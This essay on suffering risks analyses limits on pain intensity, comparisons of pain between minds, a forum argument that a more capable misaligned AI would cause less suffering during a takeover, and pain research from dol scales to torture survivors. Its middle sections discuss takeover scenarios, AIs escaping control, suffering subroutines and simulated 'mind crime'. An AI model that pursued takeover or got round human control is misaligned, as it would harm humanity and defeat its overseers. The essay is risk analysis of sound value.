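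The speed of light may prevent one mind from growing this large. A signal takes roughly a billionth of a second to cross Lloyd's laptop, and in that time a single bit could flip ten billion times. Light takes about 16 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit. A mind spread around a star would therefore have to think very slowly or let its parts work mostly on their own. By Bostrom's reasoning about the insulated wires, parts that work independently may be separate minds. In that case the extra energy would add victims without making any one of them suffer more.

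A limit on suffering at each moment also does not always limit the total. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that a civilisation with a finite store of energy could go on thinking forever in an expanding universe that kept cooling. It would alternate between activity and hibernation, and might spend half of its remaining energy in each active period. It would then use 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the original store, which never adds up to more than the whole. If this were possible, a mind could suffer for an infinite subjective time, even though its pain was finite at every moment.

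### Whether the altered victim is the same person

An agent would have to change a person's brain, or replace it with a different kind of mind, to make that person suffer beyond the human ceiling. In the 2020 forum discussion, one person suggested that this creates another limit, because an agent that wants a particular individual to suffer may at some point be unable to increase the suffering without turning that individual into someone else. The user who had asked the question was not reassured, and expected to remain the same person after any rewiring.

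How much an agent could increase a victim's capacity for pain before the victim became someone else depends on which features make someone the same person over time. On Turchin's memory-based view, there might be no limit, since the agent could leave the memories alone. If character and concerns matter too, the limit would depend on whether the agent could change the capacity for pain without changing them. A small change, such as preventing the victim from losing consciousness, might have little effect on identity. Building a mind a thousand times larger would be a much greater change.

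Some philosophers think a person's link to a future self can be a matter of degree. Suppose someone cares about a future self's pain in proportion to the strength of that link, and that each redesign doubles the worst pain the victim can feel but halves the link (both figures are made up). After three redesigns, the pain would be eight times as intense and the link one eighth as strong, so the person's selfish reason to fear the pain would be no greater than before. If each redesign left three quarters of the link in place, that reason would grow to about 3.4 times its original strength. So loss of identity stops a threat from becoming more frightening only if the link weakens at least as fast as the pain increases.

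Someone who expected the change to make them a different person would still have a lot to fear. The agent could first hurt them up to the human ceiling, and the change itself might amount to their death. But if they cared only about themselves, they would have no reason to give up anything more to prevent the suffering that came after the change.

None of this reduces the harm to the mind that suffers, which feels the same pain whether or not it used to be the person the agent threatened. A target who cares about other people has as much reason to protect that mind as to protect any other stranger.

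### Comparing pain in different minds

Claiming that an altered mind suffers ten times as intensely as a human could requires some way to compare the two. People can roughly compare their own pains because they remember them, but nobody has felt someone else's pain to compare with their own. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, Mathers doubts that the maximum intensity of pleasure can vary between conscious individuals. He thinks that one of the best ways to make sense of comparisons between minds implies that the maximum intensity of pleasure, and of pain, is the same in every mind that can feel them.

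If Mathers is right, all minds have the same ceiling and no redesign could raise it. But this does not follow merely from the difficulty of comparison. If pains in two minds cannot be compared, it is as wrong to call their maximums equal as to call one of them greater. Mathers needs a positive reason to line up the two ranges, and a commenter found a problem with doing so. One person's worst suffering might be 20 times as intense as their greatest pleasure, while another's is 40 times as intense. There are then several ways to put them on a common scale:

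| What the scale treats as equal | Second person's worst suffering compared with the first's |
|---|---|
| Their worst suffering | the same |
| Their greatest pleasure | twice as intense |
| The whole span from worst to best | about 2.5 per cent more intense |

Neither person's experience shows which scale is correct. Mathers conceded that such differences probably defeat the "naive normalization strategy" he had suggested, and said he would need to know more mathematics to tell whether anyone could fix it.

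Shulman and Bostrom raise the related objection that methods giving every agent's preferences an equal say might give a digital thermostat the same weight as a psychologically complex mind.

The commenter proposed comparing minds by small steps instead. Two identical brains in the same state should feel the same pain, although Mathers doubted even this if their bodies or surroundings differed. If the second brain differed only in having less sensitive pain-causing neurons, its pain would probably be less intense. A long series of such changes could connect two very different brains, and if every step changed the intensity in the same direction, one could rank the pains at either end. If some steps increased the intensity and others reduced it, one would also have to know the size of each change.

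The commenter thought the steps would almost never all point the same way for animals of different species, because their brains differ in so many ways. But a malicious superintelligence could make a digital copy of a human brain and then change it in ways designed to make its experiences more intense. The difficulty of comparison is therefore less reassuring in this case than for a mind designed from scratch.

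The method might also show which of two pains is worse without showing by how much. One could ask the digital copy how much worse each change had made the pain, but the commenter was unsure that the copy's answers would be valid. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value*, a list of research questions, asks whether felt intensity is a single quantity, and whether two equally intense pains could differ in badness because one mind is more conscious of its pain than the other. Someone who accepted the ranking but not the measurement could agree that the altered copy suffered more intensely than any human and still have no number for intensity in the formula for expected harm.

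## The case that a more capable AI would cause less suffering

In March 2026 a writer on an internet forum argued that if a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with what people want) is going to turn against humanity and win, we should hope it is very capable. The writer accepts that a more capable AI would be more likely to win, but expects it to cause much less suffering while it takes control and afterwards.

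### A faster victory and less use for living things

One part of the argument is that a very capable AI could take over by the quickest method available. If it had something as powerful as molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, the takeover might last only hours or days, and most people would die before they understood what was happening. An AI only slightly better than humans would have to fight for much longer with cruder weapons, and long wars cause great suffering.

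The writer puts more weight on what the AI would do with people it kept alive. Humans farm animals because they can't yet make meat and leather from scratch as cheaply. They keep dogs for company or status, and breed some of them into shapes that cause chronic pain. In both cases, people have no good way to get what they want without the animal. A weak misaligned AI might depend on humans in the same way, using them as workers, to predict how other humans behave, or as parts of systems it could not yet build. A strong one could make machines for all these jobs.

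This would apply even to an AI that wanted something from humans for its own sake. Developers try to give AI systems goals that involve people, so a misaligned system might end up with a distorted version of such a goal. The forum essay *p s risks to contemporary humans* supports this premise by observing that when current systems fail, they usually pursue something correlated with their training objective. An AI that valued human praise, for instance, might keep real people to provide it, but a more capable AI could build something that satisfied the same desire better.

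The writer concludes that suffering would peak at a middle level of capability, where an AI can defeat humanity but still needs living things. On this view, even someone who expects alignment to fail would have a reason to delay the failure until AI was more capable. Faster progress would not necessarily help, because an AI that was improving quickly could still turn against people while it was fairly weak.

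A quick death involves little suffering, but that does not make it a good outcome. The argument compares takeovers only by the suffering they cause and ignores the value of the lives they end. It also assumes that a strong AI would leave few people alive to suffer. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a blog post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, says a takeover would probably kill a large fraction of humanity but that literal extinction is unlikely. Its author calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. Survivors of a fast takeover might still live well or badly.

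### What happened as humans became more capable

Human history fits the first half of this pattern better than the second. Sotala and Gloor point out that technology has created new sources of suffering as well as removing old ones. Better ships made possible the transatlantic slave trade, which carried close to 12 million Africans into slavery. Modern farming maltreats animals to maximise production, and people slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012.

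Ben West, whose essay Sotala and Gloor discuss, thinks people are generally "not evil, just lazy", and farm animals because it is the most efficient way to produce meat. If growing meat from cells became cheaper, the same desire for efficiency could end animal farming. Machines have already reduced the demand for slaves and forced labour.

Slavery is the best historical case for the idea that suffering peaks at intermediate levels of capability, because technology first expanded slavery and later made it less useful. But laws and campaigns against it also helped to end it. Farming may not have peaked yet, so it isn't evidence that suffering falls at higher levels of capability.

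Some people will pay extra for a product that did not require an animal to suffer, so a substitute can begin to replace animal farming before it is the cheapest option. An AI that gave suffering no weight would switch only when the substitute served its goals better, so it might go on using living things for longer than humans would at the same level of capability.

### If the AI might lose

The writer assumes throughout that the AI wins or eventually will. If the AI might lose, a more capable one could cause less suffering per victory and still be more dangerous, because it would win more often.

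The numbers in this table are made up. In the first three rows, the strong AI causes a fifth as much suffering when it wins but is six times as likely to win, so the expected suffering from its victories is higher. The next two rows add the suffering from failed attempts.

| | Weak AI | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 10% | 60% |
| Units of suffering if it wins | 100 | 20 |
| Expected suffering from victory | 10 | 12 |
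| Units of suffering if it loses | 5 | 5 |
| Expected suffering from defeat | 4.5 | 2 |
| Total expected suffering | 14.5 | 14 |

Counting failed attempts makes the weak AI slightly worse than the strong one, because it loses so often. But a failed attempt might also frighten people into adopting policies and technical measures that prevent later takeovers. The writer considers this "warning shot" the strongest objection to the practical advice about delay. If each defeat prevented 2 units of later suffering, the totals would fall to 12.7 for the weak AI and 13.2 for the strong one, making the strong AI the greater danger again.

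The writer replies that warning shots apply to a different case, where people stop the AI in time, so they do not affect a claim about AIs that win. That is correct, but anyone deciding whether to delay has to consider both cases. The writer does not say how likely people are to make good use of a warning.

A more capable AI may also be more likely to turn against people. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons to expect the overall risk to rise. More capable AIs could do more reasoning that nobody can read, which would make serious misalignment more likely and harder to detect. Companies would give them more important work and supervise them less. They would also be better at escaping control and gaining power.

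That post gives rough guesses of how large the risk would be if a company made no special effort to deal with hidden misalignment. For AIs that tripled the pace of AI research, the risk would be about as bad as a 0.25 per cent chance of a takeover. It would rise to about 5 per cent for AIs that made research ten times as fast, and to 25 per cent for AIs just able to do all of it without useful human help. The post describes these numbers as very uncertain, and they cover only AIs at or before the point of full automation, which may be well short of superintelligence. But if the chance of a takeover did rise a hundredfold, expected suffering would fall only if the suffering in each takeover fell by more than 99 per cent.

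### If the weak AI becomes strong

One reader objected that the argument fails for an AI that wants humans to suffer. The writer answered that such an AI would be almost equally bad whether it started out weak or strong, because a weak one would grow into a strong one and then inflict the same suffering.

This reply also weakens the main argument. If a weak AI soon becomes a strong one, an AI that merely uses people will soon stop needing them. The extra suffering from starting weak could still be terrible for everyone alive, but it would be limited by the number of people on Earth and the time the AI took to grow.

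Suppose all today's roughly eight billion people suffered for ten years before the AI could replace them (ten years is a made-up figure). That would be 80 billion years of suffering. If one in every hundred trillion of the 10^25 minds that a single star might support suffered for one year, the total would be 100 billion years.

A strong AI could fill far more space with minds than a weak one. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, expects an AI that had gained control of Earth to colonise the galaxy, and warns that it might not care about the suffering of less powerful creatures. So whether a strong AI would cause more suffering than a weak one depends much more on whether the things they eventually build can suffer than on how they treat humans at first.

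### Workers and simulations that can suffer

The writer briefly concedes that the substitutes a strong AI built might be sentient (able to feel) and so might suffer too. The case for less suffering depends on this point, because replacing a billion human workers with a billion digital ones reduces suffering only if the digital ones suffer less or not at all.

Sotala and Gloor explain why a capable AI might build workers that suffer. Many animals evolved to feel pain, which suggests that pain may be the simplest way to make a creature avoid damage and failure. A superintelligence could need vast numbers of robots or smaller programs to carry out its plans. If they worked most efficiently when they could feel pain, a superintelligence indifferent to their suffering would have no reason to leave that ability out. Sotala and Gloor call such programs suffering subroutines.

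These workers might not have pleasures to make up for their pain. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson has proposed that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing from danger, while positive ones encourage play and exploration that build skills, friendships and other resources. Sotala and Gloor point out that an AI in full control might want its workers to respond correctly to problems but have little use for workers that build their own resources. It could then give them something like fear without anything like joy.

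Evolution used pain to make animals avoid damage, but a superintelligence might find a better design. David Pearce has suggested that minds could run on "gradients of bliss", in which a worse situation feels less pleasant but never painful. Such a mind would still have a reason to avoid damage. Other designs might need no feelings at all. Greater intelligence would help an AI discover these options, but an AI indifferent to suffering would choose among them by the resources they required.

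Nobody knows which design would be most efficient. Bostrom has warned that anxious or unhappy minds might be the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects digital copies of human brains to spend most of their time working and still be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that Hanson's forecast depends on economic pressure happening to favor well-being. The risk of accidental suffering also depends on how complicated a program has to be before it can suffer. An AI could create enormous numbers of suffering programs by accident if very simple ones can suffer, but such accidents would be rarer if suffering requires something more specific, such as a particular kind of model of oneself.

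Speed could increase suffering. Bostrom has estimated that 10^14 potential lives are lost for every second of delay in colonising space. Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligence that accepts this figure and aims to maximise happiness minus suffering. It might use robots that suffer if painless ones would take longer to develop. Haste would then cause suffering, whereas in the March argument a fast strategy shortens it.

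A superintelligence might also simulate people in many situations to study human psychology, or simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how common other civilisations are. Simulating evolution could repeat hundreds of millions of years of wild animal suffering. If the simulated minds are conscious, Bostrom calls mistreating or destroying them "mind crime".

*p s risks to contemporary humans* explains that an AI that uses suffering as a means needs only as much of it as its goal requires. Simulations also take up resources that the AI could use for the goal itself, and Bostrom expects it to discard them once it has learned all it can from them. Gloor has pointed out that an AI that cared only about protecting a single paperclip would be an exception. It would have almost nothing else to use a galaxy's resources for, so it could run simulations for even a tiny gain in the paperclip's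 safety.

A more capable AI could cause less simulated suffering because it might predict human behaviour from theory, without running a conscious mind, just as an engineer can calculate whether a bridge will hold without building it. But it would also have far more computing power for any simulations that remained useful, which could increase the suffering. The March argument includes only the first effect.

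### Goals that are close to human values

Better substitutes can reduce suffering only when the suffering is a by-product of something else the AI wants. They would not help if the AI wanted the suffering itself, whether out of cruelty, as punishment or as leverage over someone who cared about the victims.

A small mistake in an AI's goals could lead it to pursue suffering. Suppose its developers had described human values accurately but an error made the AI pursue the opposite. It would then try to bring about what people most want to avoid. *p s risks to contemporary humans* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has informally put the chance of this at 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten. Less extreme mistakes are also possible. Sotala and Gloor give the example of Victorian doctors who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought it might cause improper dreams.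 An AI that learned human values from the wrong period, or gave such a value too much weight, might preserve pain that it could easily prevent.

For this reason Sotala and Gloor think an AI whose goals were almost right could cause far more suffering than one whose goals had nothing to do with people. That complicates the advice to delay failure, because researchers who used the extra time to bring an AI's goals closer to human values might make both complete success and this sort of near miss more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* counts research on designs that make near misses less likely among the most robust targeted ways to reduce s-risks.

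Even an AI that learned present-day values perfectly could cause a great deal of suffering. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (jonleighton and david-veldran, July 2026) argues that discussions of AI safety have overlooked this possibility. It sorts the risks into human misuse of AI, uncontrolled AI with the wrong goals, and uncontrolled AI that faithfully follows flawed human values. The paper's concern about the third is that existing societies do not prioritize preventing suffering, and that a powerful AI could make this permanent.

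Some of their scenarios fit the March argument well. A misaligned AI that exploits humans as resources, for example, might stop once it had better resources. The argument does not fit the scenarios in which an AI follows flawed values, because a more capable AI would do more of what those values favoured. Such an AI might expand factory farming, spread wild animals and their suffering to new places, or create more lives that contain severe chronic pain. If people valued traditional farming for its own sake, the AI would not end it just because artificial meat was cheap.

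According to jonleighton and david-veldran, the underlying problem is values rather than technology. They want governments and developers to assess how AI systems affect suffering, make preventing it a priority and keep humans in responsible control. They also call for international cooperation based on compassion. Their table of scenarios shows that greater capability would not necessarily reduce suffering, but it gives no probabilities, so it doesn't show how likely such a failure is.

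### Ability and inclination

An anaesthetist knows far more about pain than any medieval torturer did, and uses that knowledge to prevent it. A superintelligence could likewise be more able than humans to cause suffering but less inclined to do so.

So a more intelligent agent could be able to inflict worse suffering even if the March argument is right about what it would do. In a made-up example, if greater capability doubled an AI's chance of having power over its victims and let it make their suffering ten times as severe, but also made it fifty times less likely to use that power, the expected harm would fall by 60 per cent.

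However, low inclination to cause suffering is less secure than low ability. An AI with no use for suffering today might find one if its goals or circumstances changed, and it would already be able to cause it. Sotala and Gloor describe a safeguard, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that would limit an AI's ability to cause suffering. Developers would avoid giving the AI a complete account of human values, so that if an error reversed its goals, it would lack the information needed to work out which outcomes people consider worse than death. A sufficiently intelligent AI might work that out by studying people, but it would need a reason to try.

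## Evidence on how intense suffering can become

Researchers have tried to measure pain since the 1940s, and some of their results bear on whether pain has an upper limit and whether anything can raise that limit. All the measurements come from humans, and nearly all depend on people reporting what they feel.

### The dol scale

Hardy, Wolff and Goodell (1947), in *Studies on Pain*, tried to measure pain the way others had measured brightness and warmth. They applied heat to a small patch of skin for three seconds at a time to find how much stronger the heat had to be before the pain felt different. A difference counted as noticeable if the subject recognised it in two trials out of three. The three researchers were the main subjects.

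Researchers who tested heat pain on themselves could notice an increase in heat of about 3 per cent just above the pain threshold, the weakest heat that hurts. Near the top of the range, they needed an increase of more than 40 per cent to notice a difference. They reported that heat beyond about three times the threshold caused no noticeable increase in pain, and called this level the "ceiling" pain. They counted 21 noticeable steps from the threshold to the ceiling and defined a "dol" as two steps, which put the ceiling at 10.5 dols. By comparison, they cited about 570 such steps for brightness and 90 for warmth.

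The evidence for the ceiling was thin. The strongest heat damaged the skin, so measurements at that level varied by as much as 50 per cent. Two of the five people who compared the ceiling heat with a level well below it felt no difference. Only one subject is recorded as being unable to tell a still stronger heat from the ceiling. However, the researchers also believed in a maximum because the strongest heat produced its full pain almost at once, while weaker heat hurt more as it continued.

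Even a well-established ceiling on pain from heat might reflect a limit in the skin rather than a limit on how much pain a person can feel. Hardy and colleagues suspected that the strongest heat disabled most of the nerve endings near the surface. If so, more heat could not make those endings send a stronger signal to the brain. Someone at the ceiling for one patch of skin might still feel far worse pain from a kidney stone.

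People in severe pain may also be poor judges of small changes in it, so a difference they fail to notice may still exist. Counting steps in pain does not show how large each step is. The twenty-first step is 21 times as intense as the first if every step adds the same amount of pain, but about 100 times as intense if every step makes the pain 26 per cent more intense.

Hardy, Wolff and Goodell (1948), in *Studies on Pain*, tested whether the noticeable steps in pain were equal in size. They gave three experienced observers and 70 medical students a pain of 8 dols, then pains of 1 to 8 dols, and asked what fraction of the first pain each one was. The observers' average answers matched the dol scale, and the students' were generally within one dol of it. For example, a pain of 4 dols seemed about half as intense as one of 8. Noticeable steps in loudness, by contrast, are larger for loud sounds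 than for quiet ones.

This is some of the best evidence that felt pain does not rise sharply, but the comparisons stopped at 8 dols. In older ratings from the same laboratory, which covered the top of the range, three subjects rated heat on a scale where 10 meant the worst pain they had ever experienced. They gave the strongest heat an 11 or a 12, having discovered that they could feel more degrees of pain than they had imagined. People who rate pain from memory may likewise underestimate their maximum.

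The 1948 paper also warns against confusing the intensity of a pain with a person's overall distress. Distress depends heavily on how much of the body hurts, what the pain might mean and whether the person knows when it will end, none of which the dol scale measures.

The heat device, known as the dolorimeter, was popular for testing painkillers, and more than twenty research teams had published results from it by 1950. *The rise and fall of the dolorimeter* (Tousignant, 2010) describes how it competed with the clinical trial and was eventually replaced by it. Other laboratories struggled to get thresholds as consistent as its inventors had. The anaesthetist Henry Beecher argued that a brief pain in a calm laboratory is unlike the pain of an illness, which a patient may take as a warning of disaster.

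Nizami and Barnes (2022), in *Discrediting the "Discrediting" of Psychophysics*, dispute later writers' claim that Beecher discredited the dol scale. They argue that he attacked the use of pain thresholds to test drugs and never showed that the scale was wrong. That seems fair, but they add no new measurements, so the ceiling still depends on measurements of a handful of people in the 1940s.

### Sensation and unpleasantness

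Suffering depends more on how unpleasant a pain is than on how strong the sensation is, and the two can grow at different rates. In *The validation of visual analogue scales as ratio scale measures* (1983), patients with chronic pain and healthy volunteers rated the sensation and unpleasantness of six levels of heat. The ratings rose in proportion to the stimulus raised to a fixed power, which was 2.1 for sensation and 3.8 for unpleasantness. Doubling the stimulus would therefore make the sensation about four times as strong and the unpleasantness about fourteen times as great.

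Results from six levels of heat cannot establish what happens at the extremes, and pain could not keep rising that steeply forever in a brain with a limited number of cells. The exponent also depends on the kind of pain. *Integration of Noxious Stimulation Across Separate Somatosensory Communications Systems* reports exponents close to 1 for pain from electrical stimulation and from loud sound, so in those cases pain grew roughly in proportion to the stimulus. When people felt both pains together, their ratings were close to the sum of their ratings for each pain alone. That fits Philip Trammell's idea that pains in different parts of an experience add up, at least for pains mild enough to study in a laboratory.

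*Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity* found that people who reported more pain did not show correspondingly more brain activation, so brain scans may not be a substitute for people's reports. The differences in ratings were probably not just differences in how people used the scale, because people who gave low ratings also needed larger increases in heat before they reliably reported more pain. If scans cannot show which of two humans is in more pain, they are unlikely to show whether a redesigned mind is in more pain than a human.

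### The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis

Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies consciousness, argued in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* (2019) that each extra point on a pain scale multiplies the pain instead of adding a fixed amount. If so, a 10 could be hundreds of times as bad as a 2.

Some of his evidence came from people who had designed pain scales. Justin Schmidt, who rated the stings of more than 80 insect species on a four-point scale, said that ten stings at one level were equivalent to one sting at the next. Schmidt was reporting his own impression, and ten stings may not be ten times as bad as one.

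People usually notice a change in a stimulus only if it exceeds a certain proportion of its original strength, so someone who can just tell 100 grams from 106 needs a bigger difference at 200 grams. The standard explanation is that the senses compress strong signals before we experience them. Gómez-Emilsson thinks instead that for pleasure and pain, the experience itself grows enormously and we are bad at noticing changes in it once it is intense. The dol experiments are evidence against this for heat pain up to 8 dols, because people who compared those pains directly judged the steps to be equal.

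One critic objected that the essay confused pain with the badness of an experience. Many people enjoy the burn of spicy food, and people with a rare condition called pain asymbolia feel pain but do not mind it. A tenfold increase in the sensation might therefore increase suffering much less than tenfold. Gómez-Emilsson answered that pain overwhelms everything else above a certain intensity. He gave the example of an experienced meditator who could tolerate broken bones without suffering, but not a kidney stone. The 1983 experiment is also some evidence against the objection, since unpleasantness rose faster than sensation.

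Gómez-Emilsson (2022), in *Review of Log Scales*, stood by the general picture but called the precise numbers a work in progress.

By then Gómez-Emilsson had data from a small survey, which he published in 2023 with Chris Percy of the University of Derby in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*. The paper defines valence as how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. They hypothesize that the most intense pleasures and pains people can have are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and that such extremes are common enough to matter for policy. The opposing view, which they call constrained valence, is that the most intense experiences are at most ten times as intense as the mildest, or that anything beyond this is too rare to matter.

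The survey used 97 responses from people on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks. Another 13 were excluded because they looked like jokes or the work of bots. Respondents described their most painful experiences, rated them from 0 to 10 and said how many times worse the worst was than the second worst. They answered the same kinds of questions about pleasure.

The median answer was that the worst pain had been twice as bad as the second worst. Among the 77 people whose answers were clear, the middle half of the answers ranged from 1.5 to 5 times as bad. The median ratio for pleasure was also 2.

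Gómez-Emilsson and Percy point out that if each level of pain were twice as bad as the one below it, about six steps would take a person from the mildest pain to one 100 times worse (six doublings make 64 and seven make 128). But nobody observed those lower steps. A person whose pains never varied by more than a factor of ten could also have a worst pain of 10 units and a second worst of 5. That would be surprising only if they had suffered many severe pains, because the gap between the worst two would then probably be smaller. The argument therefore depends on how many severe pains people have had and can remember.

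#### The simulations

To test this, the researchers simulated people who each had 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences, with 1,000 people in each version. In one set of simulations, intensities followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which extremes are very rare. In the other, they followed a lognormal distribution, which tends to result when many factors multiply each other, and in which a few experiences are far more intense than the rest. For each simulated person, the researchers divided the intensity of the most intense experience by that of the second most intense.

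The lognormal results were closer to the survey at almost every point, and closest when each person had 1,000 experiences. The published comparison uses the answers about pleasure, but the researchers say the answers about pain lead to the same conclusion.

Before comparing the results, they rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1. The test therefore compares the pattern of the ratios, and a good fit does not confirm that anyone had a pain 100 times worse than their mildest. The survey's pattern could also reflect how people use numbers. If most respondents say "twice as bad" and a few say "50 times" for emphasis, the answers will have a long tail even if the intensities of the pains do not. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge that some people may have exaggerated, and suggest that future surveys check for it.

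#### A kink in the scale

The answers did not match the same people's ratings. The median rating was 9.6 for the worst pain and 8.0 for the second worst, which would make the worst only 1.2 times as intense. Some 86 per cent of respondents gave a higher ratio in words than their ratings implied.

The researchers suggest that rating scales have a "kink". People may use the numbers evenly up to about 8 or 9, then squeeze all worse experiences into what remains of the scale. The last point or two could cover a tenfold increase in intensity or more. This would explain why research on everyday well-being, where few people report extremes, finds that people use the scales fairly evenly.

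The survey's scale described an 8 as pain so intense that it is hard to think of anything else, and many respondents rated their worst pain well above that. If they used the scale as described, pain can keep getting worse after it has taken up nearly all of someone's attention, which would weaken the argument that attention limits how bad pain can get. But someone at an 8 can still think of other things with difficulty, so a 9.6 might only mean that the pain took up their remaining attention.

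#### Facts against the hypothesis

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy list six facts that seem to count against a wide range, and answer each of them.

| Fact | Why it might count against a wide range | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| A nerve cell has to pause after it fires | This limits how much activity a brain can produce | The limit could be very high |
| The ear becomes less sensitive as sounds get louder | Pain might level off in a similar way | Pain could get worse even when people cannot be sure that it has |
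| People tend to return to their usual level of happiness after major events | Feelings may stay within a narrow band | Adapting over time does not limit how bad one moment can be |
| Each extra unit of a good usually brings less benefit | Feelings may be harder to increase the stronger they are | Any limit could be far above everyday levels |
| The more dissatisfied people say they are, the likelier they are to make a change, roughly in proportion | People may be using rating scales evenly | Satisfaction with a job or house may have a different range from pain |
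| Intense feelings probably cost energy | Evolution would make them only as strong as necessary | Many causes of pain occasionally coincide, so the brain needs spare capacity |

They also give three facts in favour, though none is a measurement of how bad anything feels. Some brain activity in monkeys follows a heavy-tailed pattern, with a few bursts far larger than the rest. The makers of some pain scales say that each step up the scale multiplies the pain. Some events in life are far more extreme than anything most people go through, and presumably feel far more extreme too.

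Their replies mostly show that the limit on how intensely humans can suffer could be high, not that there is no limit. In the reply about nerve cells, they more or less accept that there is one.

The paper also includes a thought experiment, meant to show that a wide range would be a real feature of experience and not just a choice of units. Someone's pain increases by the smallest amount they can notice, again and again, until they pass out or stop noticing any change. A person with a wider range would count more steps. The dol experiments were a limited version of this and found 21 steps, well short of 100. They covered only one kind of pain, though, and damage to the nerve endings in the skin may have ended the count early.

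If the hypothesis is right, the worst pain a human can feel may be much worse than most people think, including most people who have been badly hurt. An agent could then cause unprecedented suffering by bringing people closer to the limit of what humans can feel, without having to raise that limit. The survey provides no evidence on whether the limit could be raised, because every respondent had an ordinary human brain.

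### Genes that change sensitivity to pain

Medical genetics bears more directly on that question because it shows what happens when one part of the pain system is built differently. The gene SCN9A contains the instructions for a channel in the nerve cells that carry pain signals from the body. The channel lets sodium into the cell, which helps a weak signal grow strong enough for the cell to fire.

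James Cox and colleagues (2006), in *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, studied three families in northern Pakistan in which some members had never felt pain. These members had two faulty copies of the SCN9A gene, so the channel it encodes did not work. They could still feel touch, warmth and cold. People with this condition often injure themselves badly because they feel no pain that would make them stop.

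Other mutations make the channel overactive. In inherited erythromelalgia, it opens too easily, and mild warmth can bring on severe burning pain in the hands and feet. In paroxysmal extreme pain disorder, it is slow to shut off, and people have sudden attacks of intense pain. More common variants may have smaller effects. Frank Reimann and colleagues (2010), in *Pain perception is altered by a nucleotide polymorphism in SCN9A*, found that among 578 people with osteoarthritis, those with a less common version of the gene reported somewhat more pain.

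The overactive channel clearly lowers the pain threshold, since things that would not hurt most people become painful. It can also make nerve cells fire more often in response to the same stimulus, so an ordinary stimulus may hurt more. But neither effect shows that the person's worst possible pain is worse than anyone else's. If the brain limits how intense pain can get, a stronger signal from the nerves would just bring pain to that limit sooner. Nobody has shown that people with these disorders have a higher maximum, and it is hard to see how anyone could without a way to compare pain between people.

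A single gene can lower the maximum intensity of pain. People without a working version of the ion channel it encodes appear to feel no pain from injury, however severe. They can still feel fear and grief, so this does not lower the maximum for suffering in general.

Genetics therefore gives more support to David Pearce's belief that biology could be redesigned to reduce pain than to his warning about suffering beyond the human range. The known mutations that increase pain make it easier to cause and more frequent, without extending that range. An agent that could alter the brain itself might extend it, but there is no natural example to study.

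### What survivors of torture report

Laboratory pain is brief, and subjects know they can stop it. Torture survivors had no such control, and research on them is the closest human evidence on what makes deliberately inflicted suffering worse for the victim.

The psychiatrist Metin Başoğlu and two colleagues interviewed 279 survivors from the wars in the former Yugoslavia for *Torture vs Other Cruel, Inhuman, and Degrading Treatment* (2007). The survivors rated how distressing each thing done to them had been and how little control they had felt over it. The researchers also assessed them for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

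Survivors' ratings of physical torture overlapped considerably with their ratings of humiliating or psychologically manipulative treatment, although some governments had argued that only severe physical pain should count as torture. Physical torture did not significantly predict PTSD or depression once the researchers took other factors into account. How distressing and uncontrollable survivors had found the whole experience was a better predictor. A 2009 study by Başoğlu of 432 survivors from the former Yugoslavia and Turkey again found no link between physical torture and PTSD.

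An earlier Turkish study suggested that the victim's state of mind also matters. *Psychological preparedness for trauma as a protective factor in survivors of torture* (Başoğlu and colleagues, 1997) compared 55 political activists with 34 people who had no political involvement and had not expected arrest. The non-activists had been tortured less severely but had more psychological problems afterwards. Less prepared people also recalled feeling more distress during the torture. The activists' beliefs, or knowing what to expect, may have protected them, but people who become activists may also differ in other ways.

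These findings are easy to overstate. Survivors were recalling events from years before, and people with PTSD may remember having felt more helpless than they did at the time. The studies could not include anyone who had died. PTSD is also a measure of lasting harm, and a pain could be unbearable while it lasts but leave little trace, or be bearable but do lasting harm. And, as with the kink, if survivors rated almost everything near the top of a short scale, the scale could not have shown which treatment was worst.

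Still, the results suggest that suffering depends on more than the strength of the pain signals the body sends to the brain. They fit the warning in the 1948 dol paper that distress depends partly on what a pain means and when it will end. They also give some support to Turchin's view that suffering is worse when it seems inescapable.

Greater intelligence might add little to the suffering a captor can cause, because human captors of ordinary ability already make their victims feel completely helpless. But people differ in what distresses them, and an agent that understood its victim better might have more influence over how bad the experience was. The studies did not measure the captors' intelligence, so they cannot show whether it made a difference.

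### Evidence from present AI systems

Nobody knows whether any current AI system has experiences that feel good or bad. Researchers have recently looked for behaviour and internal activity that would be relevant if one did.

Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, had language models play a simple game for points. They told the models that the highest-scoring option would also cause them pain of a stated intensity. Some models maximized their points when the stated pain was mild but gave up points when it was severe. The only "pain" was a word in the instructions. Human writing contains many descriptions of people avoiding severe pain, so a model trained on it could copy the pattern without feeling anything.

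In May 2025 Anthropic released its AI model Claude Opus 4 along with a welfare assessment. The model consistently preferred to avoid harmful tasks and showed what the company called apparent distress when users kept asking for harmful content. Anthropic later let the model end some abusive conversations, but said it was very unsure whether the model had any moral status. The assessment provides evidence of a consistent preference, but it does not measure suffering.

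A model's answer about how it feels is useful only if it can detect its own internal states. Jack Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) by adding the pattern for a particular concept to a model's internal activity and asking whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, which is far too unreliable to trust a model that rates its own distress at 9 out of 10.

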